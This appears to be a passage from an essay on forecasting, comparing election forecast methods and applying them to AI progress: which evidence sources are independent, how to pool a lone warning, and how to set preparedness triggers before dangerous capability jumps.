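More forecasters don't always bring much more information, and political experts are a good example. *Predicting elections* (Graefe, 2018) examined 452 expert forecasts of the four presidential elections from 2004 to 2016. In 62% of the forecasts, the expert correctly anticipated whether the polls were too high or too low. Yet the typical expert was 7% less accurate than a simple polling average from the same day. This can happen when experts adjust in the right direction but too far. If the polls are 1 point too low and an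 expert adds 3 points, the error grows from 1 point to 2. Graefe's results suggest that the experts followed the polls and made too little use of the fundamentals, so asking another expert mostly adds another reading of the same polls.

### Asking people who will win

Citizens' forecasts may contain information that polls lack. Polls ask respondents only how they themselves will vote, but people predicting who will win can also draw on what friends, relatives and colleagues have told them, including people who would never answer a survey.

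Rothschild and Wolfers (2012), in *Forecasting Elections*, used American surveys from 1952 to 2008 that asked the same people whom they intended to vote for and who they expected to win. The majority answers to the two questions pointed to different winners in 77 cases, nearly all of them state contests. The majority's expectation was right in 60 of these and its voting intention in the other 17. People's expectations were about as informative as if each respondent had polled 20 friends.

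Small samples explain part of this advantage. The average state sample had only 38 people, which gives a margin of error of 16 points on a candidate's share. If each respondent's answer reflects the views of 20 friends, the sample is effectively about 760 people, with a margin below 4 points. Asking about expectations improves a large poll much less. In the national surveys, which averaged about 1,200 people, expectations predicted the president correctly in 12 of 15 elections and voting intentions did so in 11.

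Rothschild and Wolfers also found that people's expectations predict less well when they rely on shared information. Respondents who know from the news that one side is ahead will just repeat the polls. The USC Schaeffer Center sees this problem in asking people how the whole country will vote, but less risk in asking how their friends and family will vote.

Researchers at the Complexity Science Hub (CSH) in Vienna have tested that question. CSH's *Why Traditional Polls Were Wrong About Trump* (2025) reports that the question did better than the standard one in eight elections. In Austria in 2024, with 990 respondents, its average error for each party was 1.9 points, compared with 3 points when people were asked how they themselves would vote. This evidence comes from the team that promotes the question. Mirta Galesic, who helps lead the team, wrote after the 2020 American election that the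 question had wrongly suggested a narrow Electoral College win for Trump. The sample was too small to forecast individual states well.

Citizens' expectations have a mixed record in the votes discussed here. In 2016 they were the most accurate of PollyVote's methods, though they overestimated Clinton. Before the Brexit referendum, they put Remain at 52.0%, further from the result than the polls were. In October 2024 they had Trump slightly ahead in the popular vote, while polls had Harris about three points ahead. Trump won the popular vote.

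Researchers could similarly ask engineers how much AI has sped up their colleagues' work as well as their own. The answers would cover colleagues who ignore surveys. But engineers at the same company may have heard the same impressive stories about AI, so their answers could be wrong in the same way.

### Which evidence about AI is separate?

Combining people's forecasts has improved predictions about AI, but only to a limited extent. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the median forecast in the 2022 tournament was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical participant's across all resolved questions, which is roughly the gap between a middling participant and one who beats 84% of the others. Simple trend extrapolation did just as well as the median. Taking the median removed individual mistakes but not the shared expectation that AI would progress slowly.

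A larger gain would require sources whose errors have different causes.

| Source | Main ways it can mislead | Overlap with other sources |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark trends | Tests favour tidy tasks and become too easy | High between benchmarks |
| Computing power | Nobody knows how much a given ability requires | Low |
| Revenue | Prices and customers' enthusiasm can change | Fairly low |
| Measured speed-up of research | Staff may overrate AI's help, and extra computing power may be the real cause | Moderate |
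| Access to unreleased models | Few people have it, and companies can withhold evidence | Moderate |
| Forecasts by AI systems | The systems learn from human writing and read the same news | High with human forecasts |

The ratings in the last column are judgments. Computing power and revenue look most independent of benchmarks, because neither depends on how testers choose tasks. AI Digest's readers overestimated progress on one software repair test but far underestimated revenue, which somewhat supports including revenue.

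The measured speed-up of research is not fully independent of the benchmark trend. METR's main estimate for Anthropic used an internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, so a fault in the underlying benchmarks could affect both the trend and the apparent acceleration. The estimate is still more timely than a public benchmark because it included unreleased models, like the one behind the Riemann proof.

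AI systems can produce many forecasts cheaply, but this mostly adds forecasters rather than different methods. Different companies train their models on much of the same text, and in 2026 those models, like most people, predicted that AI was unlikely to solve the most famous mathematical problems soon.

Separate kinds of evidence can also lose their value when forecasters put them into one model, as Lifland and colleagues did in August with time horizons, coding uplift and revenue. They also made their forecasts conditional on development going as fast as is technically feasible. If a law or a shortage of money slowed the companies, all the forecast dates could be too early, however each author weighted the three kinds of evidence.

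The gain from combining all six sources is hard to estimate because it depends on how strongly their errors correlate. Six sources whose errors correlate at 0.6 are equivalent to only 1.5 independent ones, while at 0.2 they are equivalent to three. Election forecasters can estimate such correlations from decades of results, but AI forecasters have only a few years of scored questions, many of which depended on the same improvement in language models.

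### One warning among ten

The choice of averaging rule matters most when one person disagrees strongly with everyone else. Suppose ten people forecast whether AI will gain a certain dangerous ability this year. Nine say 1% and one says 50%. The table shows the pooled forecast under three common rules, with its log score (lower is better).

| Rule | Pooled forecast | Log score if it happens | Log score if it doesn't |
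|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 1% | 4.61 | 0.01 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 1.6% | 4.15 | 0.02 |
| Mean | 5.9% | 2.83 | 0.06 |

To get the geometric mean of odds, a forecaster converts each probability to odds, multiplies the ten odds together and takes the tenth root. The nine forecasts of 1% each have odds of 1/99 and the one forecast of 50% has odds of 1, so the result is (1/99)^0.9, or 0.016, which is a probability of 1.6%.

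The median protects against typing errors and cranks, which matters in a big survey. If 1% of the answers from a panel of 339 experts are careless, each question will have about three of them. But if six of ten people said 1% and four said 50%, the median would still be 1%, and most readers would want to know about the four who said 50%.

The mean is correct if exactly one of the ten forecasts is right and nobody can tell which, because there is then a 10% chance that the true figure is 50% and a 90% chance that it is 1%. The mean therefore suits combining models with incompatible assumptions. However, it can give too little weight to someone with good reason to be confident that nothing will happen. If an outsider says 10% and an insider who has watched the model fail says 0.1%, the mean is about 5%. If the insider goes down to 0.01%, the mean stays at about 5%, whereas the geometric mean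 of odds falls from 1.0% to 0.3%.

The geometric mean of odds is also consistent with Bayes' rule. If a piece of news doubles everyone's odds, it doubles the pooled odds too. However, this way of pooling lets one overconfident person nearly override everyone else. If nine people say 50% and one says one in a trillion, the pooled forecast is 6%, and a single forecast of exactly zero makes it zero.

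The mean beats the median on the log score if more than about one in 36 lone warnings like this one come true. Nobody has a long enough record of lone warnings about AI to know whether that many do. It would help to ask the person who said 50% for their reasons and publish them beside the pooled figure, because someone who has seen an unreleased model deserves more weight than someone who has read an alarming article.

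On about 850 resolved Metaculus questions, giving recent forecasts more weight improved accuracy more than switching between these three rules did.

Some forecasters also push the pooled forecast towards 0% or 100%. This is justified when people have separate evidence. If three people start at 50% and each has different evidence that justifies 70%, the combined evidence justifies 93%, so an average of 70% is too cautious. But if all three have read the same poll, 70% is already right. The adjustment has improved forecasts in geopolitical tournaments, where the participants were individually too cautious.

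Extremizing the pooled forecast, usually by raising its odds to a power greater than 1, would have made the Brexit forecast worse. With a power of 2.5, Fisher and Shorrocks's 66.5% for Remain becomes 85%, and the Brier score worsens from 0.44 to 0.72. The same adjustment would turn the 1.6% in the example into 0.003%, which removes the warning. Evidence about AI overlaps so much that the adjustment is hard to justify.

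### Preparing for a forecast that fails

If all the forecasters lack a piece of evidence, no averaging rule can supply it, so people who depend on forecasts should also prepare for more than one outcome, for example by planning around ranges instead of medians. The AI Futures Project's August forecasts for an automated coder show why planning around ranges can be easier than it sounds.

| Author | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
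|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The three forecasters' early dates differ by only five months, though their late dates are 40 years apart. So a government that wants to be ready for anything with at least a 10% chance doesn't have to decide whose median is best. But the three are colleagues who use the same model, so their agreement about the early date could be a shared error. And a range alone isn't enough to decide what to do, since few organisations can stay fully prepared from 2027 to 2070.

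Scenarios can fill part of that gap. A hospital could plan what to do if next month's AI models could break into its network, without first agreeing on how likely that is. This takes staff time. Detailed scenarios can also seem more likely than they are, because each added detail makes a story more vivid but less probable. If a scenario has five independent details, each with an 80% chance of being right, the chance that all five are right is about 33%.

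Precautions are more expensive, so the probability matters again. If a jump in AI would do damage worth 100 and a precaution that prevents the damage costs 3 a year, the precaution is worth taking when the yearly chance of a jump is above 3%. In the example of the lone warning, the mean is above 3% but the other two rules give probabilities below it, so only the mean would justify taking the precaution.

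A cheaper approach is to prepare the precaution and use it only when an agreed indicator, such as a test score, passes a set level. In the next table, the yearly chance of a jump is 2%, and staying ready costs 0.2 a year. The indicator gives timely warning of 80% of jumps and a false alarm in 10% of years without one.

| Policy | Expected cost per year |
|---|---|
| Do nothing | 2.0 |
| Take the full precaution every year | 3.0 |
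| Stay ready and act on the indicator | 0.9 |
| The same, but every warning comes too late | 2.5 |

The numbers are invented, but they illustrate a real problem. Even under the best policy in this example, about six in seven alarms are false. A company that has delayed several products for nothing will be tempted to raise the level that triggers an alarm, so it should agree on the indicator, the level and the response beforehand, preferably with someone outside the company.

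The agreement also has to cover uncertain measurements, such as the METR estimate that was too uncertain to show whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold in its own safety policy. A rule that applies when the upper end of an estimate's uncertainty interval reaches the threshold would give earlier warnings but more false alarms than a rule based on the central estimate.

The trigger must also leave enough time to respond. If time horizons double every 4.7 months and a precaution takes five months to put in place, the trigger should be set at about half the dangerous level. If the measurement could also be too low by a factor of two, the trigger should be set at about a quarter. If the measurement then turns out to be accurate, the precaution will be ready about four months early, which has drawbacks too.

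A trigger at a quarter of the dangerous level works only if progress passes through the levels in between. If a single new model advanced by more than two doublings, it could pass the trigger and the dangerous level on the same day, and only precautions already in place would help. Anyone who wants protection against a jump of that size has to keep those precautions in place every year, including years when no jump comes.
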